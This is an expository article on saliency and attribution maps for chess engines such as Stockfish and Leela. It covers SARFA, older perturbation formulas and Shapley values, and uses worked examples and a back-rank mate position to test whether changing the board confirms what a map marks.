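# Saliency and attribution maps for chess engines, and whether changing the board confirms them

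## What a chess engine computes, and what it means for a piece to matter

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move, usually with an estimate of which side is better. The two best-known engines, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero (Leela), play far better than any human, but their output doesn't explain their moves. When Leela recommends giving up a rook, for example, it outputs only a numerical evaluation and a line of moves.

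Saliency maps are one attempt to supply the missing reason. A saliency map is a picture of the board in which each square or piece has a score for how much it mattered to the engine's output. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, describes the usual form as a transparent overlay on the input. Each score is called an attribution, and so is the act of assigning it. Researchers produce these maps with several methods, which often give high scores to different pieces, so a map needs checking. The obvious check is to change a piece the map marks and see whether the engine's output changes.

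### A position with a known answer

The example position has seven pieces. White has a king on g1 and a rook on e1. Black has a king on g8, a rook on a2 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. In the diagram, capital letters are White's pieces and lowercase letters are Black's.

```
8  . . . . . . k .
7  . . . . . p p p
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . . . . . .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  r . . . . . . .
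1  . . . . R . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

It is White's turn, and moving the rook to e8 (written Re8) is checkmate. The rook attacks along the eighth rank, so the black king can't stay on g8 or move to f8 or h8, and its own pawns occupy f7, g7 and h7. Black could still survive by capturing the rook on e8 or blocking on f8, but Black's rook on a2 can't reach either square in one move.

The rules of chess alone determine which of Black's pieces the mate depends on. If the pawn on f7, g7 or h7 is removed, the king can escape to the vacated square, so Re8 is no longer mate. Re8 is still mate without the rook on a2.

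### Value, policy and Q-value

An engine's value is its estimate of how good a position is. Stockfish reports it in centipawns, nominally hundredths of a pawn. Leela's network gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, the simplest way to turn them into one number is Q = W − L, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

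The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected result of playing move a in position s. In the position above, Q(s, Re8) is 1, while every other move leaves White three pawns down in a rook ending. Playing a leads to a new position s′ in which the opponent is to move, so Q(s,a) = −V(s′), where V is the value for the side to move.

A policy is the set of probabilities a network assigns to the legal moves in a position. It ranks the moves but doesn't directly measure how good each one is.

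How much a piece seems to change the value depends on the scale. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) converts Stockfish's centipawns to a winning percentage with a formula from the chess site Lichess, 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)). On that curve, going from 0 to +1 pawn adds 9 percentage points, and going from +9 to +10 adds about one. A piece can therefore look important in centipawns but negligible in winning chances. There is also no agreed curve. The Lichess formula puts +3 at 75%, while *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) treats a Stockfish score of +3 as a winning chance of over 99%. Since version 15.1, the Stockfish team has tied a score of +1 to the likelihood of winning rather than to the value of one pawn.

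### One pass through a network, and a search

In a single pass, the network takes a position and outputs a policy and a value without trying any moves. An engine runs its network on thousands or millions of positions that could arise from the one on the board, and combines the results. The name "Leela" can refer to either the network or the engine. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the network alone.

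Leela's method is Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of positions one visit at a time. Each visit starts at the current position and walks down the tree, at every step taking the move with the highest Q + U. Here Q is the average value of everything the search has so far found below that move. U is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected:

U = c · P · √N_parent / (1 + N)

P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of visits the move has had, N_parent is the number of visits to the position it is played from, and c is a constant. At the end of the walk, the network evaluates the new position, or the search uses the actual result if the game is over there. The search then updates the averages along the path with that value. When time runs out, Leela plays the move with the most visits.

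Search makes the engine much stronger. Ruoss and colleagues measured one Leela network at 2292 Elo (the chess rating scale) when it played its policy's top move, 2418 when it played the move leading to the best value, and 2858 when it used 400 search simulations per move.

A single pass through the network can even miss a mate in one. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows a position in which a queen capture on h7 is checkmate. Leela's BT4 network gives that move a policy probability of 28.8%, but gives a pawn capture on g7 35.8%. A search should correct this within a few visits, because 28.8% is high enough for the search to try the mating move early and find that it wins. A map of the network's top move would then explain a different move from the one the engine plays.

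### How Stockfish differs

Stockfish relies on a much smaller network and a much larger search. Its alpha-beta search works through moves and replies, and drops a line once one side clearly has a better option elsewhere. Pálsson says it searches about 20 million positions per move, compared with 20,000 for AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose design Leela follows. The Stockfish team reports that version 18 searches more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware.

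In older versions of Stockfish, programmers wrote the evaluation by hand as a weighted sum, f(s) = Σ wᵢcᵢ(s), where each cᵢ measures a concept such as material, mobility, king safety or passed pawns. The terms of the sum partly explain an evaluation, but they show how much each concept contributed rather than how much each piece did. Version 12 introduced a small network called NNUE (for "efficiently updatable neural network"), and in version 16.1 the Stockfish team removed the handwritten evaluation. NNUE returns a value but no policy, so anyone who wants to know why Stockfish chose a move has to compare Q-values instead of move probabilities.

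The two engines are also trained differently. Leela's networks learn from games that the engine plays against itself. The policy learns to predict the share of visits that the search gave each move, and the value learns to predict the final result of the game (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). Stockfish's network learns from positions that already have a score. For version 19, the Stockfish team rescored hundreds of billions of these positions with a strong Leela network. This makes the two engines less independent than their designs suggest, so agreement between their maps is weaker evidence than agreement between maps for unrelated engines.

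### The board as the network receives it

*Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023) describes the standard encoding for Leela-type networks. Each combination of piece type and colour has its own 8×8 grid of zeros and ones, called a plane, so six piece types in two colours make 12 planes. In the back-rank position, the plane for Black pawns has ones on f7, g7 and h7 and zeros everywhere else, and the plane for White rooks has a single one on e1. Seven of the 12 planes contain only zeros, and seven of the 768 entries are ones.

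Leela's newer networks are transformers, and they slice the same data by square. Each of the 64 squares gets a list of 12 entries with at most a single one in it, and the board is turned to the viewpoint of the side to move. The full input is longer. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, whose Leela network has 191 million parameters, count 112 numbers per square:

- 96 for the current board and the seven before it
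- 8 that flag repeated positions
- 4 for castling rights
- 1 for the side to move
- 1 for the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move
- 2 constants left over from older networks

The past boards complicate experiments that edit the position. Deleting the f7 pawn from only the current board produces an input in which the pawn vanished without a capture, while deleting it from all eight boards produces a consistent input that describes a game nobody played. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) avoids this choice by using a version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned to read only the current board.

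Removing one pawn can change several of Stockfish's inputs at once, because version 18 added inputs that record which pieces are under threat and version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. A score for one input therefore does not by itself give a score for a piece.

### Three questions people ask of a map

The question "Why this move?" is about why the engine chose Re8 over the alternatives. To answer it, we measure the Q-value or policy probability of Re8 relative to those of the other moves. In the back-rank position, a good answer includes White's rook and the three pawns but not the rook on a2.

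The question "Why this evaluation?" is about what produced the value. Suppose an evaluation does no searching and just counts material, with a pawn worth 1 and a rook worth 5. White has 5 and Black has 8, so the score is −3. Removing Black's rook on a2 raises the score to +2, while removing Black's f7 pawn raises it only to −2. A map of this evaluation would mark the a2 rook most strongly, even though the mate does not depend on it. The map would still be accurate, but the evaluation it describes is crude. If the evaluation includes a search, the value is a forced win for White, and removing the f7 pawn turns that win into a rook ending with White two pawns down, so the pawn's attribution changes sign as well as size.

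A single network's move choice and evaluation can also disagree. Sandmann and colleagues collected puzzles whose solution appears in a middle layer of Leela's network but is not the move the final policy chooses. In 97.0% of them, the network's value was higher for the position after the correct move than after the policy's move. These puzzles were selected because the policy fails on them, so we can infer little from them about ordinary positions. When the policy and value disagree in this way, maps of the two would explain opposite preferences.

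Hammersborg and Strümke set out to answer what information the network used, which is a broader question than the other two. To know that Re8 is mate, one has to establish that the rook on a2 cannot reach e8 or f8. That takes information about a2, even though removing the rook changes nothing. One also has to know that e2 to e7 are empty, which a map that scores only pieces cannot show.

### Changing the board to check a map

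An interventional test changes something on the board or inside the network and measures how the output changes. A deletion test takes a piece off the board. A replacement test moves a piece, swaps it for another or adds one, and keeps the position legal. The back-rank position shows how much the results of these two tests can differ.

| Change | Kind of test | What happens after Re8 | Still mate? |
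|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the pawn on f7, g7 or h7 | Deletion | The king steps onto the empty square | No |
| Remove the rook on a2 | Deletion | Nothing new | Yes |
| Move the rook from a2 to a8 | Replacement | The rook captures on e8 | No |
| Move the pawn from h7 to h6 | Replacement | The king steps to h7 | No |
| Swap the f7 pawn for a Black knight | Replacement | The knight reaches neither e8 nor f8 | Yes |

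Deleting the rook on a2 doesn't affect the mate, but moving it to a8 prevents it, so the mate depends partly on the rook's distance from the back rank. The mate also fails if the f7 pawn is deleted, but it still works if a knight replaces the pawn. It therefore depends on Black having a piece or pawn that blocks f7 and cannot interfere from there.

Some pieces cannot be deleted because the resulting position would be illegal. Each side must have a king, and removing a piece that shields a king can leave that king open to capture by the side to move. Stockfish 19 checks positions more strictly than earlier versions did and shuts down with an error when it receives an invalid one.

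Monroe and Chalmers give a deletion test on a real network, using a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish. Black can push a pawn to b4 and trap White's rook on b3. Their network gave that move a probability of 37% and put Black's chances at 40.3% win, 54.1% draw and 5.6% loss. They then removed White's pawn on b2, without which the trap no longer works. The probability of b4 fell to 4.76%, a rook move became the most probable, and Black's winning chance dropped to 17.1%, even though White had one pawn fewer. Hammersborg and Strümke warn that removing one piece tends to change the whole character of a position, which makes that piece's contribution hard to isolate, and this example supports their warning. The drop in value is the loss of the trap minus the gain of a pawn, and the test doesn't measure either part separately. It is still strong evidence that the b2 pawn mattered to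 the choice of b4.

One way to judge a whole map is by its confirmation rate, the share of pieces marked as important whose change alters the move or value by more than a stated threshold. Suppose a map of the back-rank position marks the three pawns and the rook on a2. If each piece is deleted in turn and passes when Re8 is no longer mate, the three pawns pass and the rate is 75%. If the output is instead the material count, with a threshold of two pawns, only the rook passes and the rate is 25%. A confirmation rate therefore means little without the output, the kind of change and the threshold used. It also doesn't measure what a map leaves out. A map that marked only the f7 pawn would score 100% on the mate criterion while missing the other two pawns and the rook that gives mate.

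## Removing one piece at a time to explain a move

One way to draw a saliency map is to run a deletion test on each piece in turn and convert the change in the engine's output into a score. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known chess method of this kind, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), in *Explain Your Move*. They ran it on Stockfish 10, which is several generations old and predates the engine's neural network. An appendix adds maps for an agent they call LeelaZero, but their link leads to a Go program of that name, the ancestor of Leela, and it is unclear which chess network they used.

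SARFA needs only the engine's Q-values. It removes one piece at a time, runs the engine again and compares the new Q-values with the original ones. Since Stockfish gets its Q-values by searching, a piece that only matters several moves later can still score highly. In one of the paper's examples, Stockfish gives up its queen on h7. Black's king has to capture, and then a White rook mates on h5 because a White bishop guards the escape square g6. The map for the queen move marks the queen, the rook and the bishop, although the rook and bishop do nothing on the first move.

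### The two methods it was meant to replace

Let s be the position, s′ the same position with one piece removed, and â the move the engine chose. Greydanus and colleagues had published two formulas in 2018, originally for Atari games, where they blurred a patch of the screen instead of removing a piece:

- ½ (V(s) − V(s′))², half the squared change in value
- ½ ‖π(s) − π(s′)‖², half the squared change in policy, summed over all moves

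Iyer and colleagues, in the same year, used the change in the Q-value of the chosen move:

- Q(s,â) − Q(s′,â)

Puri and colleagues criticise these formulas with a position in which Stockfish moves White's bishop to b6. The bishop traps Black's queen on c7 and rook on a5, and a White knight on a4 protects the bishop. White's own queen, on d1, has no part in the tactic. But without that queen White is far worse off whatever move it plays, so V(s) and Q(s, Bb6) both fall sharply, and Greydanus's value formula and Iyer's formula mark the queen as important. This is reasonable as an account of the evaluation, because the queen is worth a lot, but it doesn't explain why Stockfish preferred Bb6 to its other moves, which are all worse without the queen too.

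Their second complaint is about a Black pawn on c6. Removing it makes another move, Bb4, much better and leaves Bb6 about as good as before. This changes the policy, so Greydanus's policy formula marks the pawn. Puri and colleagues consider this a mistake because the pawn doesn't affect how well Bb6 works. That is debatable, because the pawn makes Bb4 less attractive and so helps explain why Stockfish played Bb6 instead of Bb4.

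The paper turns the two complaints into two requirements for a piece to score highly. Removing the piece must hurt the chosen move more than the other moves (specificity), and it must do little to change how the other moves compare with each other (relevance).

### How SARFA calculates a score

SARFA first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

P(s,â) = exp(Q(s,â)) / Σ exp(Q(s,a))

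The sum runs over the moves that are legal both before and after the removal. The drop in the chosen move's share measures specificity:

Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â)

If removing a piece lowers every Q-value by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δp is zero. This is why SARFA does not mark the queen on d1.

The second step leaves out the chosen move and calculates shares among the rest:

P_rem(s,a) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)), for a ≠ â, summing over all a′ ≠ â

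The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence then measures how far the removal has changed these shares. It is zero if they are unchanged and has no upper limit:

D_KL = Σ P_rem(s′,a) · ln(P_rem(s′,a) / P_rem(s,a))

SARFA turns the divergence into a similarity K, which is 1 when the other moves keep their shares and approaches 0 as the divergence grows:

K = 1 / (1 + D_KL)

The score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp:

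S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a piece should get a low score if either Δp or K is low.

### A worked example

Suppose White has three legal moves, with Q-values of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 pawns, and the engine plays the first. That move's softmax share is e² / (e² + e¹ + e^0.5), or 0.629. We then remove three pieces, one at a time.

Removing a knight lowers the chosen move's value to 0.5 and doesn't change the values of the other two moves. The chosen move's share falls to 0.274, a drop (Δp) of 0.354. The other two moves keep the same shares relative to each other, so K is 1 and the score is 0.52.

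Removing a queen costs nine pawns whichever move White plays. All three Q-values fall by nine, Δp is zero, and so is the score.

Removing a pawn raises the second move from 1.0 to 3.0. The chosen move is still worth 2.0, but its share falls to 0.254, so Δp is 0.375. When the chosen move is excluded, the second move's share rises from 0.622 to 0.924. The divergence is 0.243, K is 0.80 and the score is 0.51.

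The table compares these scores with the older formulas, taking V as the best Q-value and the softmax shares as the policy.

| Piece removed | Q-values afterwards | Greydanus, value | Greydanus, policy | Iyer | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 0.5, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.52 |
| Queen | −7.0, −8.0, −8.5 | 40.50 | 0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Pawn | 2.0, 3.0, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.51 |

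SARFA handles the queen as intended. Its relevance step is supposed to discount pieces like the pawn, but the pawn still scores almost as high as the knight. Iyer's simpler formula gives the pawn a score of zero.

The discount is weak because the second move was already the better of the two alternatives, so improving it further changes their shares only slightly. Even if removing the pawn made that move winning, the divergence could not exceed 0.474 and K could not fall below 0.68. Δp would keep growing, and the pawn's score would rise towards 0.65, well above the knight's.

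### The units of Q change the map

The softmax exponentiates Q-values, so its output depends on their units. Puri and colleagues don't give a unit. One could use Stockfish's centipawns directly, divide them by 100, or convert them to a winning probability. The next table repeats the example in all three units, using the Lichess formula for the probabilities.

| Piece removed | SARFA, Q in pawns | SARFA, Q in centipawns | SARFA, Q as winning probability |
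|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Queen | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Pawn | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

In centipawns, a one-pawn lead is 100, so the softmax gives the best move nearly the whole share. Any removal that changes the engine's choice then has a Δp of about 1, and the relevance step either leaves the score almost unchanged or cuts it to nearly zero. The pawn's score in the example isn't reduced, because the better alternative already had nearly all of the remaining share. If removing the pawn had instead raised the third move from 50 to 300 centipawns, K would be about 0.02 and the pawn's score would be 0.04.

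When moves are compared by winning probability, removing White's queen does change the result. It lowers the evaluation of every move by nine pawns, and because the probability curve flattens when White is far behind, the gaps between the moves shrink. The chosen move loses some of its share, and the queen scores about two-thirds as much as the knight.

The back-rank position from the previous section shows the same problem in a case where the answer is known. Suppose that Q runs from −1 to 1, that Re8 is worth 1, and that White's other 13 legal moves are each worth −0.9 because White is three pawns down. Removing Black's rook from a2 keeps the mate but leaves White with a rook against three pawns, so the other 13 moves rise to about 0.9. Re8 is already at the top of the scale, so its share drops from 0.34 to 0.08, and Black's rook gets a score of 0.41.

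Removing the pawn on f7 spoils the mate, so Re8 becomes about as good as the other moves and the pawn scores 0.42. K is 1 in both cases, since the other 13 moves remain equal to one another. SARFA would therefore mark the rook, which plays no part in the mate, about as strongly as the pawn. If the engine instead scored a mate as 100 pawns, Re8 would keep almost the whole share after the a2 rook was removed. The rook would then correctly score 0 and the pawn 0.96. Iyer's formula gives the rook zero in either unit, because the Q-value of Re8 doesn't change.

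Another reason scores from different positions are hard to compare is that Δp can't be larger than the share the chosen move started with. When Q is in pawns, a move worth two pawns with thirty alternatives worth nothing has a share of only 0.20, so no piece in that position can score more than 0.33.

### Cases the formula leaves open

Some removals make the chosen move relatively better. If removing a Black defender raised the first move in the example from 2.0 to 3.0 pawns, Δp would be −0.19 and the score −0.48. Puri and colleagues define saliency as a number between 0 and 1 but give no rule for a negative Δp. Setting negative scores to zero would leave the defender unmarked, while dropping the minus sign would mark it as though the move depended on it. Leaving the formula unchanged is also risky, because when K and Δp nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the score can take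 almost any size.

The moving piece is harder to score, because taking White's rook off e1 deletes the move Re8 and leaves no Q(s′,â) to put into the formula. The paper restricts the calculation to moves that are legal in both positions, which would exclude the move the map is supposed to explain. Yet the published map of the queen sacrifice on h7 marks the queen. One possible rule is to give the missing move a share of zero after the removal. The moving piece would then get the largest possible Δp in every position and for every engine, so its mark would not help explain why the engine chose the move.

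### Do the maps help people solve puzzles?

Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players rated between 1600 and 2000, roughly strong club level. The players saw 15 puzzles with an average difficulty of 1800. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map from one of the three methods, and the researchers recorded whether the player solved it and how long it took.

| What the player saw | Puzzles solved | Average time |
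|---|---|---|
| No map | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA map | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus map | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer map | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

Players with a SARFA map solved more puzzles, and did so faster. If every player attempted every puzzle once and the conditions were evenly split, each row would contain about 150 attempts. Chance alone would then be unlikely to produce the gap of 16 percentage points between SARFA and no map, although attempts by the same player aren't independent and the paper gives no margins of error.

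The table's other rows are less reliable. *Explain Your Move* states that Iyer's maps mark few pieces and were marginally better than no map, but in its table, players with those maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players with none and took 25 seconds longer. Either the text or the table must be wrong. The introduction also states that SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% and reduced time by 31% compared with existing approaches, but neither number matches a direct comparison between SARFA and any other row.

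A map of the correct move contains a hint about the solution, because the engine has already found that move. Marking the pieces involved narrows the player's search, while marking irrelevant ones misdirects it. The study is therefore decent evidence that SARFA tends to mark pieces that are useful for finding the move. It is less clear whether the study measured how well SARFA explains Stockfish's choice, because a chess coach could give the same hints without knowing how Stockfish found the move.

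### Comparing the maps with expert opinion

For a test that needs no new players, the authors collected 100 puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces important for playing it, and a majority vote decided which pieces counted. *Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020), an accompanying note, describes the purpose as comparing the authors' maps with what experts pay attention to.

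The maps were scored with a ROC curve, which plots the share of expert-marked pieces scoring above each cut-off against the share of unmarked pieces that do. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen marked piece scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. SARFA reached 0.92, higher than both older methods. In a position with 20 unmarked pieces, an AUC of 0.92 means that, on average, 1.6 of them outrank a marked piece.

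The dataset also provides the best evidence for the relevance step. The harmonic mean of Δp and K agreed with the experts better than Δp alone, K alone, or their average, geometric mean or minimum. So the discount seems to help on real puzzles, even though it barely changes the pawn's score in the worked example. Without the units of Q, it is hard to know how strong the discount was in the dataset's positions.

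Next they checked whether the maps were stable. In each puzzle, they removed one random piece that the experts had left unmarked, redrew the maps, and got an AUC of 0.92. Removing a random piece that SARFA itself had left unmarked also gave 0.92. They conclude that the maps are robust to irrelevant changes.

Neither result shows that Stockfish relied on the marked pieces, because a program that never runs an engine could produce stable marks that match experts' choices. Given the correct move, it could mark the moving piece, the pieces it attacks and the pieces that protect its destination. In the Bb6 example, these would be the bishop, Black's queen and rook, and the knight on a4, which are the pieces an expert would probably pick. Removing an uninvolved piece elsewhere on the board wouldn't change those marks. The program's maps would contain no information about Stockfish beyond the move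 it played.

These tests don't measure what is usually called faithfulness or fidelity. Pálsson defines it as how accurately an explanation follows the model it explains, and separates it from tests that depend on human judgment. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) applies the distinction to this dataset, noting that the dataset measures whether the maps match human reasoning and that a map can be convincing without reflecting the agent's reasoning.

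SARFA's method gives some reason to consider its scores faithful, because each one comes from changing the board and running the engine again. Except for the moving piece, a positive Δp means that the engine's preference for its move weakened when that piece was removed. The imaginary program provides no such evidence. But this evidence covers only the particular change that SARFA made. Deleting the same pieces again would mostly repeat the calculation, so an independent check has to change the board differently or measure something other than the Q-values, such as game results.

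### Re-testing SARFA on Atari agents

Huber and colleagues ran such a check on four Atari games. Their agents were deep Q-networks, which take the screen as input and output a Q-value for each action. Because a test that deletes pixels would be too similar to how these maps are made, they used an insertion test, which starts from a fully obscured screen and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, highest-scoring first. They measured the agent's preference for its chosen action as that action's Q-value minus the average over all actions. If a map has found the pixels behind the choice, this preference should return early, which gives a large area under the curve of preference against pixels uncovered.

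They obscured the screen in two ways, with black and with random noise, and they made SARFA maps in two ways, by blacking out small circles and by blurring them. These are the average results for 1,000 Pac-Man screens:

| Map | Screen obscured with black | Screen obscured with noise |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA, using black circles | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, using blurred circles | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random scores | 0.06 | −0.22 |

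SARFA with black circles had the best result of any method on the black test in Pac-Man, Frostbite and Space Invaders, and the second best in Breakout. On the Pac-Man noise test, the same maps did worse than random scores. Switching to blurred circles reversed the pattern. No method did well on all the tests, even after a search for settings that would work on both the black and noise tests. A SARFA map seems to identify the parts of the input that matter under one kind of change, but it may be a poor guide to what matters under another. For chess, this leaves open whether a piece that matters when SARFA deletes it also matters when it moves to another square.

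The same experiments support Puri and colleagues' main criticism of the older methods. When Huber and colleagues randomized the weights of an agent's output layer, Greydanus's maps changed much less than the others, even though that layer most directly influences the agent's choice. The maps became far more sensitive to those weights when the researchers measured only the chosen action's Q-value, as in Iyer's formula.

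They also found that the best formula depends on what one wants to explain. SARFA did best at explaining the choice of action. A method that measures the drop in the chosen action's Q-value did better at explaining the agent's estimate of its prospects, scoring 3.08 on the black test in Pac-Man against SARFA's 0.83. None of the SARFA maps they examined for Pac-Man marked the score display, which the other methods often marked. The display is a good clue to how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to pick the next action. White's queen on d1 has much the same role in the Bb6 position.

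Huber and colleagues write the KL divergence with its two distributions in the opposite order from Puri and colleagues. In the worked example this only changes the pawn's score from 0.51 to 0.50, but the divergence isn't symmetric, so the gap can be larger elsewhere.

### What removing pieces leaves out

Puri and colleagues list three limits of their method. The first is that it can't score an empty square, because there is nothing on it to remove. They suggest adding pieces as a remedy. In the back-rank position, a piece placed on e4 would block White's rook, which would show that the square matters.

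The second limit is that some removals produce invalid positions. SARFA skips these, so it never scores a king, even when the king is the target of the attack. Apart from the kings and the moving rook, the back-rank position has four pieces, which SARFA can score in the usual way.

A thesis from the University of Debrecen, *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations*, moves pieces as well as removing them, so it can score a king by what happens when the king stands on another square. It adapts LIME, a general method that makes many altered copies of an input, records the original model's output for each, and fits a simple model to those results. The simple model's weights become the attributions. On 102 chess puzzles, the adapted method performed about as well as the best existing techniques.

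Other methods also remove pieces but measure something different. *Some Chess-Specific Improvements for Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps* (2021) is a peer-reviewed attempt to adapt such maps to chess. Molinari's *PVCFA* (2023) perturbs the position along a whole line of moves, so the map shows how pieces take part in the entire sequence. mrcMlnr's *PVCFA* repository contains maps for the same puzzles that Puri and colleagues used, and Molinari considers these maps objectively more informative than SARFA's. They do show more of the play, but a more detailed map can still be wrong about the engine, and comparing the maps with each other can't show whether it is.

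The third limit is that SARFA removes one piece at a time and does not account for how pieces work together. Suppose that in the queen sacrifice on h7, a White knight guarded g6 as well as the bishop. Removing either piece would leave the other guarding the square, so the mate would still work and neither piece would get credit for guarding g6, even though the king would escape if both were gone. Puri and colleagues propose removing several pieces together in future work, which raises the question of how to divide the credit among them.

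## Dividing an evaluation among the pieces with Shapley values

Shapley values divide credit among pieces that work together. They are calculated by deleting the pieces in every combination. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed them in cooperative game theory as a way to split a group's winnings among its members. In chess, the members are the pieces and the winnings are the engine's evaluation.

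Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, uses Shapley values to score individual pieces. SHAP is a general explanation tool based on Shapley values, published by Lundberg and Lee in 2017. Spinnato's argument for using it starts from how people already study chess. Capablanca taught players to simplify a position until a feature such as a pawn majority becomes decisive, and later authors, including Dvoretsky, encourage players to mentally remove pieces. Shapley values do this systematically, and the resulting scores add up exactly to the evaluation. SARFA's scores don't, so they rank the pieces without showing how much of White's advantage comes from a particular rook.

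### From centipawns to shares

The first step converts Stockfish's centipawns into a value between 0 and 1 with the Lichess formula from the first section. Engines often represent a forced mate by an arbitrarily large number, so without this step a single mating position could swamp an average. The result is closer to an expected score, in which a draw counts as half a win, than to White's probability of winning, which is what Spinnato calls it. For example, the formula gives 0.5 for an evaluation of 0.00, which the Stockfish documentation equates with a nearly certain draw. Lichess based the curve on games between players rated 2300, so it describes human results rather than engine results.

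The calculation starts from a board with only the two kings, which engines score as a draw, or 0.5. The other pieces can then be put back one at a time in any order, and each changes the score by some amount as it arrives. A piece's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. Every order begins at 0.5 and ends at the evaluation of the full position, so the changes in each order add up to the difference between the two, and so do the Shapley values.

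The formula for piece i groups these orders by which pieces are already on the board when i arrives:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of pieces apart from the kings, and the sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't include i. f(S) is White's score with only the kings and the pieces in S on the board, so the second bracket is the effect of adding i to S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the pieces in S come before i. The pieces in S can be ordered in |S|! ways, the pieces after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, and all n pieces in n! ways.

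One of the paper's positions is small enough to check by hand. White has a king on f3 and rooks on e3 and e4, Black has a king on c7 and a queen on c6, and it is White's turn. The three pieces other than the kings form eight possible coalitions.

| Pieces on the board besides the kings | White's score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Rook on e3 | 98.0% |
| Rook on e4 | 98.3% |
| Both rooks | 99.7% |
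| Queen | 1.7% |
| Queen and rook on e3 | 28.3% |
| Queen and rook on e4 | 27.7% |
| All three | 50.0% |

The rook on e3 adds 48.0 percentage points when only the kings are on the board, 1.4 when the other rook is there too, 26.6 when the queen is there instead, and 22.3 when both are. Weighting these by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 gives 28.1 points, or a share of 0.28. The same calculation gives 0.28 for the other rook and −0.56 for the queen. The three shares sum to zero, as they should in a level position.

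Simply deleting each piece gives different numbers. Removing the e3 rook lowers White's evaluation by 22.3 points, removing the e4 rook lowers it by 21.7, and removing the queen raises it by 49.7. These changes don't cancel out, so they can't serve as shares of the evaluation.

### Why a share is not a removal effect

A piece's removal effect is the change in the evaluation when that piece alone is removed. It can be far from the piece's Shapley value, as two invented positions show. In both, White scores 0.9 with two attackers and 0.5 with neither. In the first position, either attacker is enough to reach 0.9, while in the second White needs both.

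| | Either attacker is enough | Both attackers are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score with one | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Score with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cost of removing one | 0 | 0.4 |

In the first position, an attacker adds 0.4 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second. In the second position, it adds nothing if it is added first and 0.4 if it is added second. The average is 0.2 in both, so the two maps are identical, even though removing an attacker changes nothing in the first position and eliminates White's whole advantage in the second. When two pieces guard the same escape square, Shapley values credit both, unlike one-at-a-time deletion, but the map doesn't show whether the guards are interchangeable.

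In the back-rank position from the first section, the result also depends on which output we score. Suppose we score only whether Re8 is mate, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The mate needs White's rook on e1 and Black's pawns on f7, g7 and h7. The score stays at 0 until the last of these four pieces is added, and each is equally likely to be last, so each gets 1/4. Removing any one of them lowers the score from 1 to 0. Black's rook on a2 correctly gets nothing.

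Suppose we score the result of the game with best play as 1 for a White win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. White wins with a rook against a bare king, and adding Black's a2 rook makes that a draw. If only the kings are on the board, adding the a2 rook turns a draw into a loss for White. These two comparisons have weights of 1/20 and 1/5, so together they give the a2 rook a share of 0.125 in Black's favour. Adding it doesn't help White in any other coalition, so its full share is at least that large. Yet removing it from the actual position changes neither the mate nor the result.

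Pálsson lists it as a favourable property of Shapley values that a feature with no effect on the output gets zero. Here, that applies only to a piece with no effect in any coalition. The a2 rook has no effect in the actual position, but it does in some hypothetical positions where other pieces have been removed, so the property does not guarantee it a value of zero.

Spinnato warns that a piece's share doesn't correspond to the change from removing it, and that the shares capture statistical relevance across hypothetical positions rather than causal influence in the original one. More precisely, every coalition score comes from changing the board and running the engine, so a Shapley value averages the effects of real interventions, most of which start from a position other than the original. The difference between a share and a removal effect also weakens the appeal to chess teaching, because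 a player who asks what would happen if a piece were gone is asking for its removal effect.

The gap can be very large in real positions. In one of the paper's examples, White has a king on g7, a queen on c7 and a bishop on f3, and Black has a king on a8, a rook on a7 and a queen on b7. White's bishop pins Black's queen to its king, and Black's queen pins White's queen. White is to move and scores 0.999.

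| Piece | Share | White's score without it |
|---|---|---|
| White queen, c7 | +0.58 | Close to 0 |
| White bishop, f3 | +0.41 | Close to 0 |
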